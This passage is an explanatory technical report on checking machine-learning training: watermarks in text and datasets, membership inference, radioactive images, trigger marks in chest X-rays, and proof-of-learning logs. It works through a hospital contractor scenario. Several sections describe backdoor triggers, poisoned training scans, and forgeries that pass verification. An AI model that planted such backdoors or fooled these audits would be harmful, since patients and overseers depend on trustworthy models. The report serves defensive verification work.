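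Dang and colleagues are the bluntest, concluding that watermarks in language models are "not ready for real-world deployments". They tested seven schemes on four language models with about 7 billion weights each, all old by 2026 standards. The models continued passages of news-like text, and the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower the better a language model predicts the text. Average perplexity was 3.35 without a watermark. It rose to 4.03 with KGW, which makes tokens on a secret list more likely, and to 36.85 with SemStamp, which accepts or rejects whole sentences.

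Dang and colleagues also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Four watermarking schemes lowered scores by at most 2.3 percentage points. Another, SIR, cut the score of the model Mistral from 58.9% to 20.9%, though they acknowledge using ready-made components for it without adapting them to the task. Two of the four models scored 24.8% and 27.2% without any watermark, about what guessing among four options would give, so their results are a poor measure of lost ability.

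These results support the narrower conclusion that some schemes badly damage the text, while others do only modest damage. Companies had also begun to use watermarks before the verdict appeared. Zhao and colleagues describe one example, SynthID, which Google uses to mark text, images, audio and video from several of its products.

Numbers in the study were especially likely to differ between marked and unmarked text, which matters more to a hospital than the averages do. The Nasdaq share index fell by 0.7% in an unmarked continuation and by 0.6%, 1.2% or 1.4% in marked versions. Random variation between runs could also change an invented figure like this, but a hospital that planned to mark its model's reports should first test whether the mark changes measurements and doses.

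Phan and colleagues ran no experiments for their July 2026 survey. They argue that detection accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether a mark is ready. When marks are rare, many of a detector's positives can be false. In their example, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate screens a million documents, of which 0.1% are marked. Only 47.4% of the documents it flags are actually marked. They also warn that false positives increase with the number of keys in use. If a provider gives each of 1,000 customers a separate key with a false-positive rate of one in a million, a detector that accepts any of the keys has a false-positive rate of about one in a thousand, assuming the errors are independent.

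For datasets, Du and colleagues compared methods on a common set of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, they marked 10% of the training images and then tested whether an audit could recognise a model trained on them. Audits that used marks were right 84.2% to 96.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% to 82.4% for audits that relied on natural traces without marking. Some marks made the classifier less accurate, and one that altered the pictures' colours reduced its accuracy from 91.1% to 64.0%.

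The marks mostly survived ordinary precautions during training. For radioactive data on a harder image dataset, varying the images and adding noise to protect privacy reduced audit accuracy from 95.0% to 89.4%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 58.8%. The details of this experiment need some caution, because two other marks have identical results, to two decimal places, for three different pairings of dataset and model. Deliberate attempts to resist the audit had more effect on some marks. Adding noise to the suspect model's answers reduced audit accuracy for one type of mark from 87.0% to 53.5%.

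Even 96.9% is hard for a verifier to use, because the figure combines missed infringers with false accusations, so the hospital can't work out d and f from it. Du and colleagues recommend that future work report accuracy at different significance levels and provide formal guarantees, since the results may become evidence in court.

### Choosing a scheme from the surveys

The hospital can choose a method by the change it wants to detect and the access it will have, rather than by the overall rankings. For the served model, that leads to the ten schemes in Gao and colleagues' survey that need the weights only at the start. For the training data, Du and colleagues provide a decision tree. Its first two questions are whether retraining is feasible and whether the auditor has permission to modify the dataset. If either answer is no, only methods based on natural traces remain. A hospital whose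 contractor has already trained the model therefore has to use these methods, which are the less accurate group of audits.

The next step is to ask the developer of each candidate scheme for the figures that the surveys omit. These include the detection rate for each forbidden change, counted per check rather than per test input, and the false-alarm rate on the approved model as an honest host would run it, with any permitted compression. A developer who has tested the mark only on image classifiers can't supply either of these figures for a language model.

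Phan and colleagues recommend that every deployed watermark have a record of its key and detector versions, its period of validity, the model and tokenizer versions it supports (a tokenizer splits text into tokens) and the data used to set its threshold. They wrote this for marked text, but it applies here too. Without such a record, a routine software update could make an old mark unreadable, and the hospital might mistake the failed check for tampering.

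## Checking that training data was unaltered and was used

The hospital's contractor starts with a folder of labelled scans and produces a file of model weights. The hospital needs to know whether the folder is the one it approved and whether the contractor trained the model on it. The first check requires a signal that changes if the data is altered, and the second requires a signal in the data that training carries over into the weights.

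### Has the dataset changed since approval?

Fragile marks for tables are older than marks for models. Li, Guo and Jajodia published one in 2004 for tables whose columns hold categories, such as blood group or diagnosis. It hides the mark in the order of the rows, so it alters no values:

1. The owner uses a secret key and each row's identifier, such as a patient number, to divide the rows into groups that an outsider cannot predict.
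2. The owner computes a keyed hash of each group and takes one bit of it for every pair of rows.
3. The owner writes each pair in one order to represent 0 and in the other to represent 1.

A verifier with the key recomputes the groups and their hashes, then compares the hash bits with the order of the rows. Editing a value changes its group's hash, so the bits no longer match, and the mismatch shows which group to inspect. A group of 20 rows holds 10 bits, so an edited group would still match by chance about one time in 1,024. However, sorting the table by date would destroy the mark without changing any of the data.

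*Embedding Trust at Scale* (Tallam, 2025) proposes watermarking scientific data as a way to verify its integrity. One neural network hides a 100-bit message in grids of measurements such as temperature, and a second network reads it back. On test data from three scientific collections, the second network recovered the full message every time. But the watermark is robust, meaning it is designed to survive noise, cropping and compression, so recovering it can't show that the data is unchanged. The tests also used one fixed message, "Hello World!", because training with random messages was unreliable, and a fixed message can't distinguish one approved version of a dataset from another.

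A watermark like this changes numbers that scientists later use in calculations. Tallam limits the damage by penalising physically implausible results during training. In the weather data, the watermarked deviations from the average had a correlation of 0.9996 with the original deviations.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) uses signatures instead. The dataset's creator computes hashes of the data and the labels, lists them in a file called a manifest, signs the manifest and enters it in a public ledger. Before training, the contractor's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. The ledger establishes the order in which manifests appeared, which a signature alone can't do because the signer may have set the clock wrong.

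For a large dataset, the manifest can hold a separate hash for each chunk, and the software can check each chunk as training reads it. But training software reads data in batches, and engineers often choose the batch size late, so a manifest that matches the batches needs a set of hashes for every size they might choose. If somebody legitimately converts the dataset, for example by decompressing it or splitting off a test set, a new manifest points back to the old one.

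### When a mark adds something to a signature

For checking an exact copy of a file, the signed manifest is better than the row-order mark. Its chunk hashes locate an edit just as well, with a negligible chance of missing it. Anyone can check the manifest's signature with the public key, whereas checking the row-order mark requires a secret key, and whoever holds that key can edit the table and mark it again.

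A mark is useful when data has been separated from its manifest. If a website strips the manifest from a download, a robust mark in the scans can lead the hospital back to the right manifest. The hospital still has to compare the hashes, because the mark shows only where the scans came from. Similarly, an X-ray shrunk for training no longer matches the hash of the original, but it may still carry a mark. A hospital that has the signed originals could check the X-ray without the mark by shrinking the original in the same way and comparing the two.

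The larger advantage is that some marks in data, unlike a hash of the dataset, leave a trace in a model trained on that data.

Neither method detects data that was poisoned before it was marked or signed. In Stokes and colleagues' system, which they present as a way to prevent poisoning, the creator makes the manifest after the dataset exists. If one of the supplier's employees has already relabelled fifty pneumonia scans as clear, the signed hashes cover the wrong labels. If a dataset consists of web links, the creator has to sign hashes of the linked files, because signing only the list of links doesn't stop someone from buying an expired domain and replacing the files.

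### Membership inference and its false positives

A matching manifest shows that the contractor received the right scans. The contractor could still have trained the model on other data. The model's own manifest can list its training datasets, but that list is only the contractor's claim, so the hospital needs evidence from the model itself.

Membership inference requires no preparation of the data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues define the basic task as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set by querying the model. They tested it on hospital discharge records, among other data. Models tend to do better on examples they have trained on, so a common test treats a low loss, meaning a small prediction error, as evidence that a record was in the training set.

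To use such a test as proof, the hospital has to know how often a model trained without the record would have an equally low loss on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model. The direct method would be to train many models in the same way but without the record. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or how the model was trained, and even if they did, training that many models would cost too much.

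Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each:

- *Newer records.* The auditor compares the record with others that appeared after the model's training data was collected. But newer articles mention newer events, and the model may find them harder for that reason alone.
- *Records from either side of the cut-off date.* These are more alike, but the comparison can't test older data. It also relies on a date that developers may report loosely.
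- *Unpublished drafts.* The auditor compares a published text with versions that never came out. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still find "Harry Potter" the likelier name, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag records that merely resemble the training data. In their scenario, an auditor brings such a result to court, and the accused company discredits it by showing that the test also flags similar records that weren't used in training. This would be a serious problem for chest X-rays, because many of them look alike.

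### One published mark and 999 decoys

Zhang and colleagues recommend inserting randomly chosen text into the data. Suppose the hospital also commissions a language model to draft radiology reports. The hospital generates 1,000 random strings of equal length, picks one at random to hide in the reports it gives the contractor, and keeps the other 999 secret. When the model arrives, the hospital measures its loss on all 1,000 strings. If the inserted string has the lowest loss, then p = 1/1000.

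This calculation requires no knowledge of how the contractor trained the model. Any model that learned nothing from the published string will rank the 1,000 strings in some order, and only one of them can come first. The draw had nothing to do with that order, so the chance that it picked the top string is one in 1,000. For a list of N strings and a test that accepts the top k,

false-positive rate ≤ k / N.

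This rule holds even if a quirk of the model puts one string first, because the hospital had only one chance in 1,000 of publishing that string. But the guarantee is an average over possible draws, so a hospital that has already drawn the unlucky string will get the same false result each time it tests that model.

For the rule to work, the published string, called a canary, should be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page's code, where only the programs that collect data will read it. The decoys must stay out of all training data. As with a trigger set, the hospital needs to commit to the list and the draw in advance. If the hospital tests 50 unrelated models, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one ranks the string first by luck.

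The hospital can also make ordinary membership inference statistically valid, because it controls which scans it hands over. It could match 100 pairs of similar scans from different patients and flip a coin for each pair to decide which scan to give the contractor and which to keep. A model that used none of these scans will have the lower loss on the contractor's scan in about 50 pairs. As with the 100 trigger pictures earlier, a count of 74 or more would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. The contractor can't train on the 100 scans that the hospital keeps. Owners who have already published all their data can't use this method.

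### Radioactive images

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) applies the same principle to images by drawing random directions instead of random strings, which are of no use for marking an X-ray classifier. An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called its features, and then scores each class with a list of weights of the same length. Both lists can be treated as arrows in a space with one dimension for each feature.

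1. For each class, the owner draws a random direction u.
2. Using an existing network, the owner adjusts the pixels of some images in the class so that their features move slightly along u. The change is invisible and the labels stay correct.
3. Somebody trains a new model on the images in the usual way. Training builds the weights for a class from the features of its images, so the weights w tilt towards u.
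4. The verifier measures the cosine of the angle between u and w, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

If the model never saw marked images, u is a random direction relative to w. In d dimensions the cosine then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d. With 512 features the standard deviation is 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 would be about 4.5 standard deviations above chance. To combine the p-values of C classes, the verifier computes

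Z = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_C),

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2C degrees of freedom if no marked data was used. A slight tilt in many classes can add up to strong evidence.

A new network arranges its features differently from the one used for marking, so the verifier has to align the two sets of features before comparing directions. To do this, the verifier runs unmarked images through both networks and fits a linear map from one set of features to the other.

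Sablayrolles and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. A network trained from scratch with 1% of the images marked gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴, and its accuracy barely changed. Three other network designs gave p-values between 10⁻²·¹ and 10⁻⁶·⁹. Two control models trained without marked data gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, which are not statistically significant.

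The training recipe made a large difference. The successful run cropped the images at random, as is standard. With fixed central crops, marking 1% of the images gave a p-value of 0.22, which is not significant. When the network used for marking had been trained on a different kind of image, the owner had to mark about 10% of the data to get a p-value below 10⁻³.

These tests require access to the weights, which the hospital lacks once a host runs the model. The simplest black-box test checks whether the model has a lower loss on marked images than on unmarked ones, and it worked only when at least 20% of the data carried the mark. The verifier can instead train a copy on the model's answers and inspect the copy's weights. This detected marks on 2% of the data, but it requires the model's full set of probabilities for each answer. Sablayrolles and colleagues claim only that their method works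 when the trainer isn't looking for the mark, since an analysis of the features would probably reveal it.

### Trigger marks in chest X-rays

Trigger-based dataset marks are easier to check through queries. The owner adds a pattern to some training examples of one class, and a model trained on them learns to associate the pattern with that class. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) does this for chest X-rays. A neural network adds a faint pattern, different for each scan, to 10% of the scans labelled "No Finding", and the labels stay correct.

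To test a suspect model, the owner takes 100 scans that do show disease and submits each one with and without the pattern. For every scan, d is the rise in the model's probability of "No Finding" when the pattern is present. A paired t-test then asks whether the average rise exceeds a margin of 0.25:

t = (average of d − 0.25) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the rises and n is the number of scans. Pairing removes differences between scans, since each is compared with itself.

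| Model and pattern tested | Average rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the marked data, correct pattern | 0.84 | 10⁻⁵³ |
| Trained on the marked data, a different pattern | about 0 | 1.0 |
| Never saw the marked data, correct pattern | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The last row is worrying because a clean model also reacted to the pattern. The test did not flag it because the margin was 0.25 and the sample was small. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the owner tested 10,000 scans and found the same average rise, the p-value would be about 0.01 and the test would flag the clean model. The t-test measures whether the rise is larger than the margin, and a model can have such a rise without having been trained on the data.

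Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the pattern resembles features that X-ray classifiers learn anyway. Sablayrolles and colleagues had a similar problem with a trigger they tried for comparison, because any random noise of the same type activated it. It should help here too if the owner draws the pattern at random from a large set and ranks it against the unused ones, because the published pattern would not reliably rank first if the model reacted to all such patterns.

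A more basic objection for the hospital is that a trigger mark is a backdoor. With X-Mark, the marked model called every diseased test scan "No Finding" once the pattern was present (a 100% success rate). This is hard to justify in a model that will read patients' scans, though it may be acceptable to a dataset owner who wants to catch unlicensed users.

### Random strings and watermarked text

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tests random strings as watermarks for language models' training data. A data owner appends one random string to every document in a collection before publishing it. Later, the owner compares a model's loss on this string with its loss on many new random strings. The p-value is the share of new strings with a lower loss.

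In experiments with small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more documents strengthened the evidence, but marking more than 200 added little. Longer sequences helped because averaging over more characters reduces the random variation in the loss. Larger training sets weakened the mark, although it stayed strong if the model grew as well. To test a much larger model, Wei and colleagues used strings already in the training data of BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. They could reliably detect strings that occurred at least 90 times.

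A variant replaces ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which readers can't tell apart but a language model processes differently. When several owners marked their collections this way, the marks weakened each other. Random strings did not have this problem, but they are conspicuous. Wu and Cao (2026) found in *SLIM* that a simple compression test flags them, because random characters compress badly.

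*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) uses invented facts as watermarks instead. The owner can check for them by asking the finished model questions, without needing its probabilities. These marks passed the compression test in Wu and Cao's comparison, but filters for repeated wording and unusually similar documents caught them.

Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that watermarked text can also leave a trace in models trained on it. In the type of watermark they used, a secret key and the last few tokens split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the generating model favours the green ones. A model trained on this text picks up some of that preference, so the verifier counts how often the suspect model chooses green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a model not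 trained on the text should choose about 250 green tokens in 1,000. If its choices were independent, it would choose 310 or more in about one in 100,000 tests.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* describes an experiment in which the chat version of Llama-2-7B wrote pairs of instructions and answers with and without such a mark. The researchers trained a second model on six mixtures, ranging from 0% to 100% marked text. Zhang and colleagues report that such tests can detect training with high confidence when as little as 5% of the text is marked. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024), a survey, treats p-values below about 10⁻⁵ as a strong trace.

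### Proprietary collections and single documents

Most owners supply far less than 5% of a model's training data. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, tested how much exposure to watermarked documents a model needs before the watermark can be detected. The owner has a language model paraphrase the documents with a watermark, then later feeds the paraphrases to the suspect model and checks which token it predicts next at each point. This test is more sensitive than letting the model write freely, but it takes a great many queries.

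The researchers found that the usual p-value formulas could be invalid because keys, documents and models interact, so they used a rank test instead. They ranked the owner's key by score against a million random keys, then divided its rank by a million to get the p-value.

They marked 1,500 documents about invented events, split them into groups, each with its own key, and mixed them into the training data of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing models trained on a group from models that were not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

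| Documents per key (approximate) | 1 pass through the data | 4 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 375 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 188 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 94 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The upper rows are based on few trials, with only two of each kind for 750 documents. This may be why the figures don't fall steadily, but the effect of repetition is still clear. In larger runs of about 10 billion tokens, a model trained once on half the collection was indistinguishable from a clean one. Eight or sixteen repetitions left a clear trace in a model trained from scratch, and a weaker one in a model already trained on other text.

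One of the two keys in these larger runs scored high even on clean models that started from the existing Qwen weights. The rank test accounts for such chance results on average but can't correct for them in a particular case. Suspect models built from the same base model may all give the same false alarm. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners may need to choose keys that don't score high on clean models.

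Loss-based membership tests did better in the same experiments, separating the two groups of models almost perfectly. But they used resources that most owners lack, such as comparison documents known to be outside the training data or a pool of reference models. Without these, the tests don't give a false-positive rate, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. A hospital that has held back scans at random should therefore use a loss-based test, while an owner who has published everything is better off with a watermark.

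Wu and Cao designed their method, SLIM, for people who contribute only a few documents. It rewrites the opening of one passage in 16 to 64 ways and gives each version a different continuation. A model trained on these versions produces unusually varied text at the point where the continuations begin. To check for this, the owner submits the original opening 60 times and measures how much the next three words vary. The owner then repeats the test with an opening that stops three words earlier and compares the results.

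With 16 versions among 500,000 scientific abstracts, the method separated marked passages from unmarked ones in a model with 4 billion weights, but not in one with 1 billion. To set a threshold without access to the base model, Wu and Cao measured 60 unmarked passages and looked for results more than two standard deviations from the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this gives a false-positive rate of about 5%, and 60 passages are too few to establish a much lower rate. The test statistic doesn't help, because it comes from comparing all 1,770 pairs of the 60 answers, and these pairs are not independent. To get a sound p-value, an owner could write 100 sets of versions, publish one at random and rank it against the other 99.

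### What a positive result leaves open

A positive result shows that the model learned something from marked data. The hospital wants to know more than that.

A positive result doesn't show that the contractor used all the data. Radioactive marks were detectable when only 1% of the images carried them, so a contractor who used a tenth of a fully marked dataset would probably pass. The hospital could divide the scans into 20 parts and mark each with its own key. A positive result for every part would then show that the contractor hadn't left out a whole part, though each part must be large enough for the test to work.

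The test also does not show that the contractor used the data unaltered. Designers want these marks to survive cropping, shrinking and rewording, so data changed in these ways could still pass. The contractor could also change the labels of scans that carry no mark, and the test would not detect it.

It is hardest to check whether the contractor *added other data*. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish checking that the disclosed data was used from checking that nothing else was, and consider the second very difficult unless the auditor already knows what to look for. The hospital's marks are only in its own scans, so they can't show whether the contractor added fifty others to plant a backdoor. To rule that out, the hospital would need evidence about the whole training run, such as a cryptographic proof of which data went into it.

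The model may also have picked up the trace indirectly. In experiments by Sablayrolles and colleagues, the trace passed from a marked model to a copy trained only on that model's answers. If a contractor trained the pneumonia model on answers from another company's marked model, it could test positive even if the contractor never opened the hospital's folder.

The hospital's contractor wants the mark to be found, because it supports the claim to have done the agreed work, whereas most of this research treats the trainer as a suspect who wants the mark to disappear. A contractor who can recognise the marked records could train on those and skip the rest. Random strings at the end of each report would make this easy. The hospital therefore needs marks that the contractor can't distinguish from ordinary data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that it is an open question whether such marks can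 also be easy for a model to learn.

### Why a negative result is weak evidence

A negative result could mean that the contractor left the data out, or that the test missed it. The size of the second risk depends on the detection rate. Suppose that the hospital thinks it equally likely that the contractor did or did not use the data, and that the test has a detection rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. After a negative result, the probability that the contractor used the data is

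0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 44%.

Detection rates are likely to be low in ordinary conditions, such as when the model is small, when it trains only once on a small collection, or when the checker has no access to the weights. Later training can also weaken a trace. After one common type of fine-tuning, the signal from one of Wu and Cao's passages weakened from −153 to −48, close to their threshold of −40. Filters that remove duplicates or odd characters may delete a mark before training starts, even if no one intends to hide anything.

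Models also don't learn some kinds of marks. *RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains why for tables of synthetic records, which hospitals may share in place of real patient data. Most table watermarks change selected rows. A generative model trained on the table learns the overall pattern and produces new rows, so the mark is lost. The paper's scheme instead adds a wave-like relationship between the columns, which a model should reproduce if it reproduces the data well. The row-order mark by Li and colleagues would disappear even sooner than most table watermarks, since most training programs shuffle the rows.

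The hospital can make a negative result more informative by measuring the detection rate beforehand. It would need to have several models trained on the marked data with the contractor's recipe, then count how many the test identifies as trained on that data. This is affordable for a small X-ray classifier but, as with membership inference, few people can afford to train a large language model just to calibrate a test.

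## Checking how a model was trained

A trace of the hospital's scans in the finished weights shows that the model learned something from them. The contract asks for more than that. It says the contractor will start from agreed weights, train on the approved scans and nothing else, follow the agreed recipe and deliver the result. As a formula, the claim is

W_T = Train(W_0, D, R, s),

where W_T is the delivered model, W_0 the starting weights, D the approved data, R the recipe and s the random numbers that training uses, for example to shuffle the scans.

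A mark in W_T cannot settle this claim, because many training processes produce the same mark. The contractor could download somebody else's model, train it briefly on the trigger pictures and pass the test. The contractor could also follow the whole recipe but add fifty poisoned scans to the data. To tell these cases from an honest run, the hospital needs evidence that the contractor collected during training.

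### Repeating part of the run

A neural network learns in small steps. At each one, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the weights to reduce the error on that batch, and changes them slightly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer log these steps so that a verifier can repeat some of them:

1. The trainer saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights, every k steps. The log also lists the examples in each batch, with signatures of those examples, and the training settings.
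2. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and has it timestamped.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the neighbouring checkpoints that lie furthest apart, loads the earlier one and repeats the k steps.
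5. The verifier accepts if the repeated weights W′ are close enough to the logged weights W, meaning d(W′, W) ≤ δ for a chosen distance d and tolerance δ.

*Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (cleverhans, 2022) explains that noise from hardware and software makes it impossible to repeat a training run exactly, so a verifier that allowed no discrepancy would reject honest trainers.

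Suppose the contractor makes 50 passes of 400 steps each and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The log then holds 200 checkpoints, or 20 gigabytes if each is 100 megabytes. Checking one interval per pass means rerunning 5,000 steps, a quarter of the original training. If the batches are random, those intervals will also use practically every scan (1 − 0.75^50 of them). The hospital already has the scans, but a trainer with private data would have to reveal nearly all of it.

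Proof-of-learning was meant to show that the trainer had done the work, but an adversary can fake the log with less work than honest training takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, producing false logs that passed verification. Jia and colleagues had previously argued that faking a log would take at least as much work as training. An earlier attack had worked only when the verifier allowed long gaps between checkpoints, but the 2022 attacks worked across different settings. Verification fails partly because the tolerance for noise also leaves room for false steps, and partly because an adversary can predict which steps the verifier will repeat. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

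Later work also found problems with proof-of-learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists its overhead for large models and its resistance to adversaries as unsolved problems. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that existing schemes relied on intuitions about how honest logs look, and that simple attacks quickly broke them.

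These schemes are also designed to catch someone who fakes the work, whereas the hospital is worried about a contractor who did all the work but slipped in some poisoned scans. Checking the largest updates makes sense if a forger has to jump between unrelated checkpoints, but a few extra scans need not cause a large update. The hospital would do better to choose intervals at random after it has received the log. If it repeats 50 of the 200 intervals, it has a 25% chance of choosing a single falsified one, and about a 95% chance of choosing at least one of ten.

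Even if a verifier repeats the training and gets a matching result, this does not fully establish which data the contractor used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a different set of examples can produce almost the same update, which a verifier that allows small differences would accept.

### Adding a mark to the log

Ural and Yoshigoe (2024), in *Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Learning Against Spoofing Attacks Using Feature-Based Model Watermarking*, combine the log with a watermark. The trainer embeds the mark in the model's features or parameters during training and records it alongside the proof. A forger then has to imitate both the training path and the mark. Their follow-up, *SecurePoL* (2025), accepts a model only if the log and the mark agree, and offers three kinds of mark: triggers tied to the model's features, small changes to a few weights, and an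 extra output branch that doesn't affect the main task.

This makes it harder for a thief who has a finished model to invent a training history for it. It does much less to stop a dishonest contractor, who knows the key, runs the real training and can embed the mark in a poisoned model as easily as in a clean one. The second check catches some forgeries that the first would miss, but it adds no information about the training data.

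### A chain of marks

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the repetition of steps with a chain of watermarks. It divides training into "shards", each of which ends once the trainer has embedded one mark.

1. The verifier sends the trainer a secret random number μ, called a nonce. For shard x, the trainer computes H = hash(W_(x−1), x, μ, id), where W_(x−1) is the checkpoint from the end of the previous shard and id identifies the trainer.
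2. Fixed functions turn H into a new mark of 512 to 2,048 bits, a key for reading it and a list of the weights that will hold it.
3. The trainer continues with the ordinary task, with an added penalty for bits that don't yet match the mark. A direct adjustment to the chosen weights helps to finish the job.
4. The trainer reads the mark back and keeps training until at least 99% of its bits match.
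5. The trainer adds random noise to some of the other weights, to make it harder to reconstruct training examples from them, and saves the result as W_x. Its hash determines the next mark, key and positions.

To check a shard, the verifier asks for W_(x−1) and W_x. It tests the accuracy of W_x on public data, recomputes the watermark from W_(x−1) and reads the bits in W_x. If at least 70% of the bits match the watermark, the shard passes and the verifier can move to the previous shard.

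Chance matches are not a concern at the 70% threshold. Unrelated weights should match about half the bits, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n) for an n-bit mark if the bits are independent. For 2,048 bits, that is 1.1 percentage points, so the threshold is about 18 standard deviations above chance. For 512 bits, it is about nine standard deviations above chance.

Checking takes much less time than repeating the training. Checking VGG16, an image classifier that took about seven hours to train, took under six minutes with 2,048-bit marks. The original proof-of-learning method took almost as long as the training, because in this comparison it repeated the whole run. Deng and colleagues say that verification needs 1.5% to 10% of the computation of traditional methods, but in their measurements, checking the smallest classifier took up to nearly 20% of the time needed to train and mark it.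 Short marks take less time to embed, which creates more shards to check.

The marks had little effect on accuracy. Embedding them and saving the proof added about 20 seconds to training for most of the classifiers. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on about 1,000 samples. Checking took 0.9 minutes, compared with 77 minutes for repeating the training. The reported shard rates imply that this run had only about three shards, so it is a weak test of a long chain.

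### Attacks on the chain

Deng and colleagues tested two kinds of forgery. The faster kind overwrote selected weights in seconds or minutes, without using any training data. It left at least 91% of the owner's bits readable, but it damaged the model. One classifier's accuracy fell from 89% to 48%, so it would fail the accuracy test.

The other attack fine-tuned the whole model and gave it the attacker's own mark. The model usually stayed accurate, and the attacker's mark typically matched on more than 95% of its bits, so the forgery could pass both the verifier's tests. The owner's mark still matched on 63.5% to 98.5% of its bits, but fell below the 70% threshold in four of the 24 cases. The paper's main claim, that the original proof keeps more than 90% accuracy after attack, is therefore true only of the less demanding attack.

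Deng and colleagues nevertheless count the fine-tuning attack as a failure because it took longer than honest training. Forging a proof for VGG16 took about 4.5 times as long as producing an honest one, but for a smaller classifier with 512-bit marks it took only 3% longer.

Whether that is enough depends on the setting. The scheme assumes a marketplace that refuses to list a model without a valid mark, and attackers who want to profit from it. Under these assumptions, no rational attacker would spend more than the cost of honest training, or remove a mark without replacing it. But an attacker who wants to sabotage a hospital's pneumonia model, rather than make money, may be willing to pay 3% extra.

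The paper also assumes that trainers may exaggerate how much work they did but "do not compromise the integrity of model training or watermark embedding". This assumption is more damaging for the hospital, because that integrity is what it wants to check. Verification also doesn't involve checking any training data, so a contractor who used the wrong scans would pass if the model did well on the public test.

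The 70% threshold also suits an owner better than a hospital. Every honestly marked model in the attack tests matched on at least 92% of its bits. A 90% threshold would have accepted all of them and rejected 17 of the 24 models the attacker had fine-tuned, but it would also have accepted the models with overwritten weights. A hospital could use a stricter threshold to detect changes to a checkpoint if it first measured how honestly marked models score.

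The chain does establish the order of the checkpoints, because the mark in W_x depends on W_(x−1), so somebody must have added it after W_(x−1) existed. The hospital could get much the same evidence without altering the weights by asking the contractor to send a hash of every checkpoint as soon as it is saved. A mark has the advantage of staying in the model, but neither method shows that training on the approved scans led from one checkpoint to the next.

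### Checking the data that went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol by which a trainer can convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. The trainer hands over the data and a series of checkpoints. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so the verifier can test whether each checkpoint fits the recent batches unusually well. This takes much less computation than repeating the training steps. The trainer also has to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines all of a program's "random" choices. The experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

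The method may not reveal data that the contractor added, such as fifty poisoned scans. Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that its detection rate for additions is low, because a model can show all the right traces of the declared data and still have trained on something else.

Liu and Sharma's own system also repeats training steps, but does so during the run. For every step, it records a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after, and it links these records in a signed chain. It then repeats a random selection of steps to check that they followed the declared procedure. The system computes each fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of directions, and Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights always changes the fingerprint.

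Because the chain covers every batch, a verifier can check not only whether a given example was used in training but also whether it was left out. This is the strongest solution so far to the problem of undeclared data, which the statistical tests for data use could not solve. The hospital could compare the recorded batches with its approved folder and reject the run if they contain anything else.

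The overhead is modest. Training a language model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The random checks work better when there are more false steps. If the system repeats 1% of steps, it will almost certainly miss a single false step, but it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps.

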